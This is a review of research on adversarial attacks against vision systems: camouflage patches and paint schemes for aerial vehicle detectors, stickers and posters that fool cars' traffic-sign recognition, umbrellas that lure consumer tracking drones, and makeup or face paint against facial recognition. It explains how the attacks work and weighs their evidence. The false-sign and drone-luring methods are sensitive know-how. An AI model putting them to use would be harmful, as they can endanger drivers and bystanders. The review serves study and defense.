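The size of the patches explains much of what happened in the desert. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 30 cm, so the small digital patch would be 48 metres wide on the ground, about ten times the length of a car. In the aircraft images, at 15 cm per pixel, it would be 24 metres wide. The printed patch was 1.2 metres wide. A high-definition video camera with a 70-degree lens records 1,920 pixels across, or about 9 cm per pixel from 400 feet, so the printed patch would fill about 14 by 14 pixels.

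To prepare one of their patches for changes of scale, Hartnett and colleagues randomly resized it during the computation to between half and twice its original size, or 80 to 320 pixels. They saw no noticeable improvement, but that range would not have prepared the patch for a picture in which it was only 14 pixels wide.

A pattern that covers a whole vehicle takes up more pixels than a small patch. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 810 pixels at 10 cm per pixel and about 200 at 20 cm. The car seen from the greater height, at 20 cm per pixel, still covers twice as many pixels as the 1-metre patch did from the lower height. A blotch one metre across is still five pixels wide at that resolution. Large shapes over a whole vehicle may therefore survive the coarser resolution when a small, detailed patch does not.

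Height also makes detection harder, because the detector has to recognise the car itself from those 200 pixels. A 4K picture has twice as many pixels across as high-definition video, which makes up for a doubling of height. The extra pixels capture more detail of both the vehicle and the pattern, so they help both the detector and the camouflage.

### Camouflage for whole vehicles and bodies

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, repainted vehicles in photographs with an image-generating model. They trained the model to preserve the vehicle's shape while lowering the detector's score. The new paintwork also had to resemble either the ground next to the vehicle or something common in that kind of scene, such as trees in a car park. The second option suits a moving vehicle better because the vehicle would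 not need new paint for every background. The US Army Research Laboratory funded the work and employs two of the researchers.

The aerial photographs show a district of New Zealand at 12.5 cm per pixel, so a car covers roughly 36 by 14 pixels. Faster R-CNN's average precision, counting any box that overlaps the car reasonably well as correct, fell from 98% to 18% when the car resembled the ground around it and to 28% when it resembled a common feature of the scene. Two earlier kinds of patch, which the researchers scaled to fit the car, left precision at 89% and 96.5%.

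Blending in was not enough by itself. When Fang and colleagues repainted the cars without trying to lower the detector's score, average precision was still 92% for cars that matched the ground and 77% for those that matched a feature of the scene. This bears on Hartnett and colleagues' objection to the whole field that a computed pattern matters only if it does at least as well as cheap alternatives such as ordinary camouflage. On edited photographs, the computed paintwork did much better than matching colours alone.

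The digital result may overstate how well the method works, though. The team enlarged each picture, which shows 14 metres of ground, from 112 to 512 pixels a side. The model can then add details less than 3 cm wide, which the original camera could not have recorded. If the detector received the enlarged pictures, it responded partly to detail that a real photograph from the same height would not show.

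For the physical test, the team attached 3D-printed cars, 18 cm long, to a whiteboard in a nearly dark room, projected the aerial scene and the camouflage onto them, and photographed them with a phone next to the projector. The camouflage counted as successful in all nine aerial scenes, but a car counted as detected only if the detector gave it a score above 0.948. The team chose this threshold because it gave the best balance of errors on ordinary images. The cars that matched a feature of the scene scored up to about 0.55, so some of them might have counted as detected at the more usual threshold of 0.5. The phone stayed beside the projector, so the test didn't include the changes in height and angle that a flying drone would bring.

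*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, produces large shapes in a different way. Its program scatters 256 points over a square and gives each a colour from a fixed camouflage palette. Every pixel takes the colour of the nearest point, forming a patchwork of straight-edged cells like the splinter patterns on some uniforms. The program then moves the points until the detector's score falls. It adjusts only 512 coordinates, compared with almost 200,000 colour values in an ordinary patch of the same size.

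A hard border between two cells would give the program no hint about which way to move a point, so it blends the colours slightly. The weight of point $i$ at pixel $p$ is

$$w_i(p) = \frac{e^{-d_i(p)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k(p)/\tau}}$$

where $d_i(p)$ is the distance from the pixel to the point and $\tau$ sets how soft the borders are. The paper uses a $\tau$ of 0.001. If the nearest point is 0.100 away and the next nearest 0.105, the nearest gets more than 99% of the weight. Only pixels very close to a border are a mixture.

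These patterns barely worked when the program pasted them as small patches onto people in ordinary photographs. YOLOv10's average precision was 45% with random cells and 39% to 42% with computed ones. When the pattern covered all the clothes of computer-rendered people, average precision was 59% to 70% with random cells and 26% to 29% with computed ones. The second drop is much larger, but the comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different pictures and training.

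The same patterns lost most of their effect when the researchers changed the colours but kept the shapes. That is a problem outdoors, where dust, haze and evening light change colours. The researchers made no claim about real cloth and used no drone or aerial pictures. Their results support the idea that a pattern works better when it covers more of the body, but the paper does not cover the effect of camera height.

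In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) printed a computed pattern in military colours, such as jungle green and desert yellow, on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers, then used a drone to film a person wearing them outdoors. They counted the share of frames in which each of five detectors missed the wearer, and concluded that the clothes stayed effective as the pose, angle and distance changed.

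The paper gives no altitude for the flight. The pattern was computed using simulated scenes in which the camera looked down at only 2 to 18 degrees below the horizontal. At 18 degrees, a drone 100 metres away is only about 32 metres above the person, who still appears at about 95% of full height. At 60 degrees the person would appear at half height, and from directly overhead the head and shoulders would hide nearly all of the shirt and trousers. The paper's description of the flight also mentions no comparison with ordinary clothes, which matters because detectors trained on ground-level photographs may miss some people filmed from a drone whatever they wear.

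On digital images, Yan and colleagues' pattern hid the wearer from Faster R-CNN in 59% of cases when the program trained at a single size and in 93% when it trained at varying sizes. The desert patch, by contrast, gained nothing from resizing. But the figures in these simulations varied in height only by a factor of 1.5, equivalent to a drone moving from 40 to 60 metres away.

### Model cars in place of vehicles

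Much of the research on vehicle camouflage relies on toy vehicles. *R-PGA*, by Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), put stickers on a 1:24 scale model car and photographed it from 20 to 50 cm away, looking down at 30 or 60 degrees. At full scale, the camera would be 5 to 12 metres from the car. YOLOv3's average precision fell from 91% to 28%.

The team also tested the design from *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers that also used 1:24 models for its real-world test. That camouflage reduced the detector's average precision to 23% in normal light, but the figure was 64% in strong light and 82% in low light, and a real vehicle would pass through all three conditions in a day.

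Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, worked on car camouflage mainly in a driving simulator, with the camera 5 to 40 metres from the car and up to 50 degrees above it. They then covered a 1:18 scale model car with printed film. The camouflage lowered the detectors' scores below 0.5 in 66% to 73% of the pictures of the model, about 10 percentage points less than in the simulator.

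A model car is a better test than an edited photograph because it includes a vehicle's curves and the errors made in printing the pattern. But the camera is close enough to record the pattern in fine detail, with little air, dust or haze between it and the car. These tests therefore avoid the conditions that Hartnett and colleagues suspected had made their patches fail.

### Why the results differ

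Hartnett and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and Yan and colleagues all attacked Faster R-CNN, which dates from 2015. The same basic design resisted printed patches in the desert but failed against computed camouflage on screen, so the age of the detectors doesn't explain the conflicting results.

The detector's age matters more for what the desert result means now. The patches there failed because the pattern that reached the detector was too small or too distorted, and a newer detector would not have restored it. Newer detectors may also resist camouflage that still works on old ones. Lou and colleagues computed a pattern on YOLOv3, from 2018, that cut the detector's average precision in simulation from 53% to 2%. The same pattern had less effect on two later and stronger detectors, reducing DINO's average precision from 90% to 74% and GLIP's from 94% to 67%. An attacker with access to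 DINO or GLIP could compute a pattern for them directly and might do better.

How well a pattern works depends on how many pixels it fills and whether that number is close to what it was optimised for. Height alone does not explain the results. The desert patches also failed in footage from closer range, and in the simulations by Liu and colleagues, camouflage generally worked better from 50 degrees above the car than from a low angle at its side. A pattern that covers a whole vehicle fills more pixels, and its size in the image can be closer to what it was optimised for if the program uses a realistic range of sizes.

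The design of the tests explains much of the rest. The desert patches were weak by today's standards. With the one exception, the program optimized them without random changes in size, angle or light, although Lee and Kolter's method allows for such changes. Hartnett and colleagues tried a single method, trained their detectors on a small budget and judged some of the results by eye. They acknowledge these limits and don't claim that every patch would fail from the air. Their test shows that a patch can badly disrupt a detector on screen yet have no effect in the field. The later papers show that patterns covering a whole vehicle or outfit can work at short range or in a simulation. Of these, only the drone flight by Yan and colleagues gives direct evidence that such a pattern works from the air, and it tested a single outfit.

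*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) is much closer in design to the desert test. The researchers placed printed patches on the roofs of full-size vehicles or on the ground around them. They filmed from a drone at about 60 metres and from about 40 metres above a side street, in sun and shade, with the vehicles parked and moving. With the same camera, a patch covers twice as many pixels across at 60 metres as at 120. The researchers measured each patch's effect on the detector's objectness score for the vehicle, and a patch could lower that score considerably but still leave it above the detection threshold.

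## Published attacks tried on products in use

In the patch tests described so far, researchers ran the detectors themselves. A weak actor usually faces a finished product, and only its maker knows which model it uses. Road-sign recognition in cars is one of the few such products on which outsiders have tried published attacks. Anyone can buy or rent a car, put up a printed sign and see on the dashboard whether the car recognises it. Outsiders can seldom test a police or military system this way.

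In these cars, a camera behind the windscreen films the road, a detector picks out signs, and the dashboard shows a speed limit or a stop sign. An attacker can put stickers on a real sign to hide it from the detector, or alter the sign so that the software misreads it. They can also put up a poster that most people would not mistake for a sign but the software does.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of altered signs by researchers at Harman, a maker of car electronics. They computed about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs, showed them on a television to a camera connected to a second model, and printed a selection of those that fooled it from nearly every angle. On a test track in the Negev desert, about 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, most of them on almost every lap. This figure includes signs that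 made the recognition system freeze for about a minute. The test used one car and only signs that had passed the strict screening, so a single altered sign that had not been screened would probably be less likely to work.

### Four cars on a car park roof

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether stickers could hide traffic signs from four recent cars. They don't identify the models but say that all four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, including one, called C2 in the paper, that recognises both.

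The team chose three attacks, published in 2018, 2019 and 2022, because the original papers had shown that each could transfer to other models in physical tests. No code was available, so the team rebuilt the attacks with advice from their inventors. Under the original conditions, two of the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals and the third worked better, so poor copying is unlikely to explain the failures that followed.

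Wang and colleagues computed each attack on two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and for a 25 mph speed limit sign. They set up the twelve resulting signs on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres away and drove past each sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h). An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show a stop sign before the car reached it, or a speed limit as the car passed it. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

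| Car and function | Altered signs that worked, out of 6 | Successful runs, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 0 | 0 |
| C2, stop sign | 2 | 6 |
| C2, speed limit | 0 | 0 |
| C3, speed limit | 0 | 0 |
| C4, speed limit | 0 | 0 |

The attacks succeeded in 6 of 90 runs (6.7%), compared with an average of 52% against unfamiliar models in the original papers. The papers' rates were a poor guide to which attack would work on a car. The 2022 attack failed in every run, although it had the highest rate, at 90%, and its inventors had reported success against a commercial car. The two signs that worked came from the 2019 attack and the 2018 attack, which had the lowest rate, at 19%. C2 failed to recognise the 2018 sign in all three runs.

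Each sign either worked in all three runs or failed in all three, so testing signs beforehand helps an attacker a great deal. An attacker who can borrow C2 can try six altered stop signs and keep the two that work. Picking a sign without testing gives a one-in-three chance against C2's stop-sign function and, on these results, almost no chance against the others. People who want to evade police cameras usually can't test beforehand.

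Three runs are too few to establish a success rate for any one sign, since a sign that worked half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. Luck can't explain why 28 of the 30 combinations of sign and car failed completely, but bright sunshine may have contributed. The team chose it to keep the light consistent, and strong light weakened patches in other physical tests.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high, because they counted every car sold by five brands but tested only one model from each of four brands.

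### What happens once a car has detected a sign

To find out why the attacks failed so often, the team tested whether the cars kept signs in memory. They parked a car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for up to a minute. When they drove past the spot, C2, C3 and C4 always responded as if the sign were still there. The speed limit appeared on the dashboard as the car passed the spot, and C2 displayed the stop sign until it had passed.

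When the software detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car has passed that position, however long that takes and whatever the camera records in the meantime. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. An ordinary tracker usually drops an object after at most three seconds without a detection.

Suppose a car detects a stop sign for one second from 40 metres away, and stickers hide the sign perfectly from then on. The attack fails because the software has already stored the sign, so the dashboard still shows it. Stickers therefore have to hide a sign throughout the approach. A poster that imitates a sign may need to be detected for only one second, because the software stores the false sign in the same way.

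To estimate the chance of success over a whole approach, Wang and colleagues divide it into stretches just long enough for the software to store a sign. If the car travels at speed $v$ and storing a sign takes time $t$, each stretch has length $vt$. If the detector can normally recognise the sign from distance $d$, the approach contains $d/(vt)$ stretches. Researchers usually measure an attack over $n$ equal sections of that distance, which may be longer or shorter than these stretches. If the attack works in a share $f_i$ of the frames in section $i$, the estimated chances of success are

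$$S_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)} \qquad S_{\text{show}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

The exponent is the number of stretches in each section. For example, suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second (22 mph), can recognise a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to store it. The approach contains three stretches of 10 metres. If researchers measured success rates over the same three stretches, the exponent is 1. With rates of 90%, 50% and 90%, the average is 77%, but the chance of hiding a sign for the whole approach is only 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 40%. The chance of showing a false sign at least once is 1 − (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1), or 99.5%. If the software needs only half a second, the exponent becomes 2. The chance of hiding a sign then falls to 16%, while that of showing a false one rises above 99.99%.

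The formula treats errors in different stretches as independent. In practice, stickers that work at 20 metres will often work at 15, so hiding a real sign is easier, and showing a false one harder, than the formula predicts. The result also depends heavily on $t$. Wang and colleagues know only that one second is enough for the three cars, so they average over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

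By this measure, the three hiding attacks become much weaker, even against the detectors for which the team computed them:

| Attack | Average success by frames | Estimated success over a whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 57% | 7% |
| 2019 | 87% | 45% |
| 2022 | 48% | 5% |

The 2022 attack hid the sign in 89% of frames within 5 metres. Between 15 and 20 metres it hid the sign in only 3% of frames, so the software would almost certainly have stored the sign at that distance. Against six other detectors, the three attacks had an average success rate of 39% when measured by frame and 13% when measured over a whole approach. A false stop sign designed by the team behind the 2019 attack had an estimated success rate of 64% against the same six detectors, compared with 12% for the team's hiding attack.

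Wang and colleagues see the similarity between 13% and the 6.7% measured on the cars as evidence that memory is a major reason for the failures. However, the 13% is an estimate for normal road speeds. The cars on the roof were driven at 5 mph, so the 50-metre approach took about 22 seconds, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The formula would give a much lower figure than 13% at 5 mph. The stickers might also do better on a real road than they did on the roof, because cars would have less time to detect each sign. C1 did not remember signs at all but still resisted every attack, so something else must have protected it, perhaps a better detector.

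Two members of the team later helped test posters designed to make cars detect false traffic signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that resemble street art or logos, some with pandas. They drove two unnamed cars past the posters ten times in each set-up, with the poster in front of the car or to one side. The dashboard showed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of the runs. Between runs, they drove the car away and made sure its memory had cleared, so that a success in one run could not carry over into the next.

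The gap between 97% and 6.7% fits the argument that showing a false sign is easier than hiding a real one. But the two studies used different methods and sign types, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of memory alone. Ma and colleagues also don't describe any runs with an ordinary poster of similar shape and colour, which would have shown how often the cars report false signs without an attack. In a survey of 121 people about the posters, 21% thought the pictures contained a real sign, and only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

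### Following a person across frames and cameras

A face-recognition system can present the same difficulty as a car that remembers signs. Once it has alerted an officer, the wanted person gains little if the next hundred frames produce no match. Staying hidden therefore requires avoiding a match the whole time the person is in view, while a single match is enough to trigger a false alert.

The comparison is less exact for trackers because people move. A car can store a fixed sign's position until it reaches the sign, but a tracker's prediction of a person's position soon becomes unreliable. Many trackers therefore also compare people's appearance, which lets them reconnect someone with an earlier track after a gap. A patch that hides its wearer for a few seconds may achieve little if the software recognises the wearer's coat when they reappear.

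An attacker can also target the step that links one frame to the next, as Jia and colleagues did with tracking software for self-driving cars. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe later attacks that make a tracker swap two people's identities or follow someone who does not exist. After a swap, the operator still sees an unbroken track, but it now follows the wrong person. This might help the person the operator was following and lead the police to stop a bystander.

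Most attacks on tracking have been digital. *PapMOT* (2025) presents a printed patch that disrupts both detection and the linking of objects between frames, and claims to be the first physical attack on software that tracks several objects at once. Dela Cruz and colleagues note that attacks on such trackers are still much rarer than attacks on detectors, and call for more work on physical attacks that cause lasting confusion about identity.

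Systems that combine visible and thermal cameras add another obstacle, because a pattern has to work on both. Dela Cruz and colleagues cite a 2023 patch that worked on both kinds of camera in physical tests, a 2025 patch designed to work across several detectors and scenes, and clothing from 2026 that the wearer can activate by heating it. They report no success rates and say researchers still don't clearly understand which physical properties affect both kinds of image. A mismatch between the two images can also reveal an attack, so the system can raise an alert if the thermal camera shows a person where the visible one shows nobody.

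Many security cameras light the scene at night with their own near-infrared light. They record the reflected light, not body heat, so a garment's brightness in the image depends on how well it reflects near-infrared. *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*, a 2024 paper, uses differences in reflectivity to make some parts of the body appear bright and others dark. The researchers photographed people in computed patterns next to people in ordinary clothes and in an all-white pattern to separate the effect of the layout from that of brightness. In a published example, the detector found the person without a pattern and missed the one in the computed pattern.

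### Drones that follow their owners

A limited search of research papers, which did not cover number-plate readers, found no independent test of patches on commercial surveillance cameras. The closest test it found used consumer drones that follow and film a person. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) bought three models (the DJI Mini 4 Pro, DJI Neo and HoverAir X1) and tried to fool them with printed umbrellas.

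These drones judge distance by the size of the box that the tracker draws around the person. If the box shrinks, the software treats the person as further away and flies the drone closer. The pattern on the umbrella makes the tracker shrink the box to a small part of the umbrella, so the drone approaches. As it does, the pattern fills more of the picture and the camera records it in finer detail, so an early success can make the next one easier. A patch that hides its wearer, by contrast, has to keep working for as long as the wearer is in the camera's view.

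Xie and colleagues made ten flights with each drone. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but it never crashed. Of the other two drones, which normally fly about 2 metres from the person, one crashed in six flights and the other in eight. Six successes in ten flights could reflect a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

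Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and a different one had done best in the laboratory. The team had designed some patterns to keep pulling the drone closer. Against trackers whose workings the team knew, these patterns brought a test drone, carried by hand to simulate flight, within half a metre every time. On unfamiliar trackers, they did worse than simpler patterns. The umbrella that fooled the commercial drones had a simpler pattern that looks roughly like a standing person, a shape that any person tracker has to recognise.

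The umbrella draws the drone closer rather than hiding the person holding it. Xie and colleagues chose this approach because an operator can select the person again if the tracker loses them. Once the drone is within reach, the person can catch it with a net gun, as the team did with the DJI Mini 4 Pro, or knock it down. But the team designed the attack mainly for drones that follow within about 20 metres, and a police or military drone that watches from much higher up would be harder to pull within reach.

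## Makeup and masks against facial recognition at protests

In 2010 Adam Harvey, an American artist, designed makeup and hairstyles that stopped the most widely used face detector of the time from finding a face. He called it CV Dazzle, short for "computer vision dazzle", after the bold geometric patterns that navies painted on ships in the First World War to disguise their size and direction. Protesters have worn this kind of makeup ever since, although the detector it was designed for went out of use around 2016.

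### The detector that CV Dazzle was designed to beat

The detector, known as Viola-Jones after its two inventors, slides a window across the picture at various sizes and decides at each position whether the window contains a face. To do so, it compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. In simplified form, each comparison computes

$$f = \bar{v}_A - \bar{v}_B$$

where $\bar{v}_A$ and $\bar{v}_B$ are the average brightness of two rectangles $A$ and $B$. In ordinary light, for example, the strip across the eyes is darker than the cheeks below it. If the cheeks average 150 on a scale from 0 to 255 and the eye strip averages 70, the difference is 80, which is typical of a face. Pale paint around the eyes and dark paint on the cheeks might change the averages to 130 and 90. The difference is then −40, and the window no longer looks like a face by this test.

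In *CV Dazzle*, Harvey looked for the cues that mattered most by using a program to search for the images that the detector rated as most face-like. These images had dark areas around the eyes, a clear nose bridge, a shadow under the nose and strong symmetry. His designs used makeup and hair to reverse or break up these features.

The detector groups its comparisons into about 20 to 25 stages and rejects a window as soon as the window fails one. This saves time because the detector can discard most of a picture after a stage or two, but it also means makeup only has to make a face fail a single stage. If the detector finds no face, the software can't make a faceprint, so recognition fails too.

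Harvey tested photographs of five looks on four versions of the detector, which missed the face in 19 of the 20 combinations. DIS Magazine's *How to Hide from Machines* reports that the looks it published also passed tests against photo software from Facebook and Google. The photographs were posed and lit like passport pictures, and Harvey warns that overhead light would change the shadows and the result. One of the four versions is designed to detect faces in profile, so its failure to find a face in a frontal picture is little evidence that the look works.

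### Why later software is harder to fool

A neural detector learns from a very large number of pictures which combinations of features indicate a face, rather than comparing a fixed list of rectangles. Those pictures usually include people with glasses, hats and hair over one eye. The detector also combines evidence from the whole area, so an odd-looking nose bridge may lower the score, but the mouth, jaw and outline of the head can still keep it above the threshold.

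Harvey estimates that security systems abandoned Viola-Jones between 2013 and 2016, and he has since advised against using his first five looks. *Computer Vision Dazzle Camouflage* (2020), an earlier version of his website, adds that developers have probably used pictures of the looks to train newer detectors. He designed two more looks for neural networks in 2020 but has published no table of results for them. He describes CV Dazzle as a method of designing camouflage for a particular algorithm, so its effectiveness can only be judged against a named algorithm.

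Bold paint can still affect newer software if it covers enough of the face. For *Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems* (2021), Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues collected 500 pairs of photographs from the web, each showing one person with and without face paint or tattoos. They tested three face detectors and two complete recognition systems, one of them commercial. The last two columns of the table give the share of pairs that each system failed to match, including pairs in which it missed a face, at a threshold that wrongly accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people.

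| Share of the face covered | Detectors found no face | Open-source system failed to match | Commercial system failed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a third | 0–1% | 0% | 0% |
| A third to two-thirds | 3–7% | 4% | 4% |
| More than two-thirds | 14–20% | 31% | 20% |

Even with most of the face covered, the systems matched 69% and 80% of the pairs. Most people in these pictures had not decorated their faces to evade recognition, so paint designed for that purpose might work better. But a protester who copies a look from social media has little reason to expect it to work against the software the police use.

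### From art project to protest

The Dazzle Club, a group of artists, began in 2019 in response to facial-recognition cameras in the redeveloped King's Cross district in central London. Once a month its members painted their faces with asymmetric patterns and walked in silence through a different part of the city. The system's owners soon scrapped it, but there is no evidence that the walks caused this or that the makeup hid anyone. Interest in the club grew in January 2020, when the Metropolitan Police announced they would use live facial recognition on the streets. "We made ourselves so visible in order to hide," Anna Hart, one of the founders, said in the Taipei Times. The club ended in 2021.

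Instructions for the makeup spread much more widely in 2020, during the American protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Martayla Poellinitz, a makeup artist in Pittsburgh, tried to use it to stop her iPhone's face unlock from recognizing her. She needed five attempts and succeeded only after adding stick-on gems, according to Digital Trends' *‘Dazzle’ makeup won’t trick facial recognition. Here’s what experts say will*.

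Unlocking a phone is a poor test of whether makeup would defeat facial recognition at a protest. A phone can use a strict threshold because a false negative only means typing a passcode. The iPhone also projects infrared dots to measure the face's shape, so Freethink's *The anti-facial recognition fashion statement* concludes that the colour of makeup doesn't affect it. That may explain why gems helped where paint had failed, although in a later experiment several people could not unlock their phones with only paint on their faces.

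Police, by contrast, often try to identify protesters from photographs taken by officers, journalists or bystanders. They crop out a face and search for it in a police database of portraits, or in a much larger collection such as that of Clearview AI, a company that has gathered faces from social media and other websites. Investigators can choose the clearest of many pictures and try another if the first finds nothing. Makeup therefore has to work in every usable picture, and someone may have photographed the protester before they put it on.

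The tutorials returned in 2025, during protests against raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the American agency that arrests and deports immigrants. L.A. Taco's *Can Anti-Surveillance Makeup Protect Protesters from Facial Recognition Software?* answered "Probably not", because the software had improved and investigators could also tell people apart by their clothes, tattoos and gait.

The closest account to a success at a protest comes from Michelle Tylicki, an artist who wore the makeup at the occupation of an open-cast coal mine more than a decade ago. Police photographed the activists as they led them away. "Never heard from them since," she told Dazed (2025). The police may never have checked the photographs against a database, or may have had no pictures to compare them with. To show that the makeup prevented identification, someone would have to run the photographs through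 the police's software alongside barefaced pictures of the same people.

Harvey's own advice in 2020 was simpler: "You can just wear a mask now." Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, agreed that a mask or bandana would defeat most systems. But Christian Rathgeb, who worked on the face-paint study, told Digital Trends that modern recognition is highly robust to masks. The Chinese company Hanwang was already selling cameras meant to identify people wearing masks. L.A. Taco reports that the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights organisation, recommends masks, bandanas and sunglasses to make identification more difficult.

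### Makeup computed for one person's face

Makeup can defeat a facial recognition network if someone designs it for a particular face using a similar network. Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues tested this in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, with ten men and ten women aged 20 to 28. The researchers put two photographs of each participant on a watchlist and used a third to design the makeup.

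Their program calculated which parts of a participant's face mattered most when FaceNet, a well-known recognition model, identified that person. The researchers added digital makeup there, checked whether FaceNet still recognised the person, and repeated this until it didn't. They used only everyday colours and techniques so that the result would look natural. A makeup artist then copied the design onto the participant's face.

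Each participant walked along a corridor three times, past two cameras with different angles and lighting: once without makeup, once with the computed makeup, and once with random makeup of about the same strength. The cameras fed ArcFace, a model the researchers had not used to design the makeup. The table gives the share of frames in which ArcFace recognised the participant, counting only frames in which the system detected a face.

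| Makeup | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.61% | 52.53% | 47.57% |
| Random | 31.69% | 35.78% | 33.73% |
| Computed | 0.90% | 1.53% | 1.22% |

With the computed makeup, ArcFace did not recognise 12 of the 20 participants in any frame, and its highest recognition rate for any participant was about 5%. Random makeup was much less predictable. It reduced the recognition rate from 35% to 4% for one woman but raised it from 50% to 54% for another.

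Without makeup, the system recognised people in 47.57% of frames, but it needed only seven frames to raise an alert, and the cameras recorded ten a second. At the average rates, and if the seven frames need not be consecutive, an alert would take about 1.5 seconds without makeup, 2 seconds with random makeup and nearly a minute with computed makeup, which could be long enough to walk the length of a corridor.

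The success on ArcFace shows that the makeup can transfer, but a wearer can't count on it. A recognition model measures the distance $d$ between two faceprints, $a$ and $b$:

$$d = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Guetta and colleagues set ArcFace to report a match when the distance $d$ was below 0.42. Suppose makeup raises the distance from 0.20 to 0.60 on the model used to design it. Another model weights the eyes, nose and cheeks differently, so the same makeup might raise its distance only to 0.35, and that model would still recognise the wearer. The makeup is more likely to work on both models if they are similar, but a protester rarely knows which model the police use.

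In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tried to find face paint that would work for any wearer against many facial recognition models. Their program adjusted the colour, width and angle of simple stripes and chevrons. On digital images, stripes computed for one version of FaceNet cut its accuracy to 0.1%, but two stronger models were still 71% and 74% accurate. Patterns computed for one of those stronger models fooled FaceNet even more thoroughly than they fooled the model itself. The paint's effect therefore depends on how strong the police's model is, as well as how similar it is to the model used to design the pattern.

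The researchers then painted 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs in even light, from two distances and in five poses. Ten models recognised two pictures as the same person with an average accuracy of 99.5% without paint, 94.9% with a random pattern and 80.2% with the best computed pattern. Five of the models stayed above 90% against the best pattern. In simulations where an image generator added the same pattern to photographs, average accuracy had fallen to 26%.

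The two experiments' results differ so much partly because Guetta and colleagues designed the makeup for each face separately, while Borsukiewicz and colleagues wanted one pattern for everyone. The pictures also differed. ArcFace recognised bare faces in fewer than half the corridor frames, so many of those faces were already close to the threshold for a match, and a small change was enough to prevent one. In the second experiment's sharp, evenly lit photographs, the paint also lowered the similarity scores, but often not by enough to prevent a match. A distant street camera may produce frames more like those from the corridor, while a press photographer's close-up is more like the photographs in the second experiment. Several participants in that experiment could not unlock their phones while wearing the paint, although half the models still recognised painted faces more than 90% of the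 time.

Tailored makeup is a lot of work for a crowd, because each person would need a design for their own face and someone skilled enough to apply it. Guetta told Communications of the ACM that the technique might not become common, because makeup that both fools the software and looks natural is hard to produce.

### Police attention and bans on concealment

Bold makeup makes a protester easy to spot, so an officer can follow them through a crowd without any software. Erik Learned-Miller, a computer scientist who helped create a standard test for face recognition, told Communications of the ACM that looking "like a mime artist" doesn't help someone who wants to be inconspicuous. Natural-looking makeup avoids this problem, which is why Guetta and colleagues chose it.

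Covering the face can also attract police attention. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* describes a man in London who covered his face to avoid a facial-recognition scan. The software did not identify him, but officers surrounded him and fined him for disturbing public order.

Software can also look for the disguise itself. *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework* (2026) presents a system for spotting disguise makeup, using examples from the web, including the public Instagram pages of professional makeup artists. Harvey had warned in 2020 against posting new looks on Instagram or Facebook, because developers would use them to improve their networks.

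Harvey's original style tips recommended makeup over masks partly because some cities ban masks, but governments can ban paint too. In 2019, protesters in Hong Kong wore masks and carried umbrellas and laser pointers to avoid identification. That October, the government used emergency powers to ban face coverings, expressly including paint, at public gatherings, with a penalty of up to a year in prison. Under such a rule, an officer can arrest a painted protester without knowing who they are, and then identify them by other means.

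According to press reports from February 2020, police in Moscow detained several activists who had painted their faces to protest against the city's facial-recognition cameras. The protest was unauthorised, so the face paint may not have been the reason for the detentions.

British police have long been able to order people in areas designated by a senior officer to remove items worn mainly to hide their identity. The Crime and Policing Bill, as proposed in 2025, would also let them ban face coverings at protests, Dazed reported. The United States has no single national rule. Some states and cities restrict masks in public, several of them under laws first passed against the Ku Klux Klan, and the exceptions vary. This was the position in 2025 and may have changed since.

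### Clothing that claims to confuse cameras

By 2026 much of the public interest had moved from makeup to clothes. Cap_able, an Italian fashion brand, sells knitwear with patterns that it says confuse facial recognition. The Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* tested several products, ranging from an $8 mask to a $770 Cap_able garment. The clothes easily evaded person detection on one commercial Imou camera, but they failed against pose-estimation software, which finds people by locating their joints and limbs.

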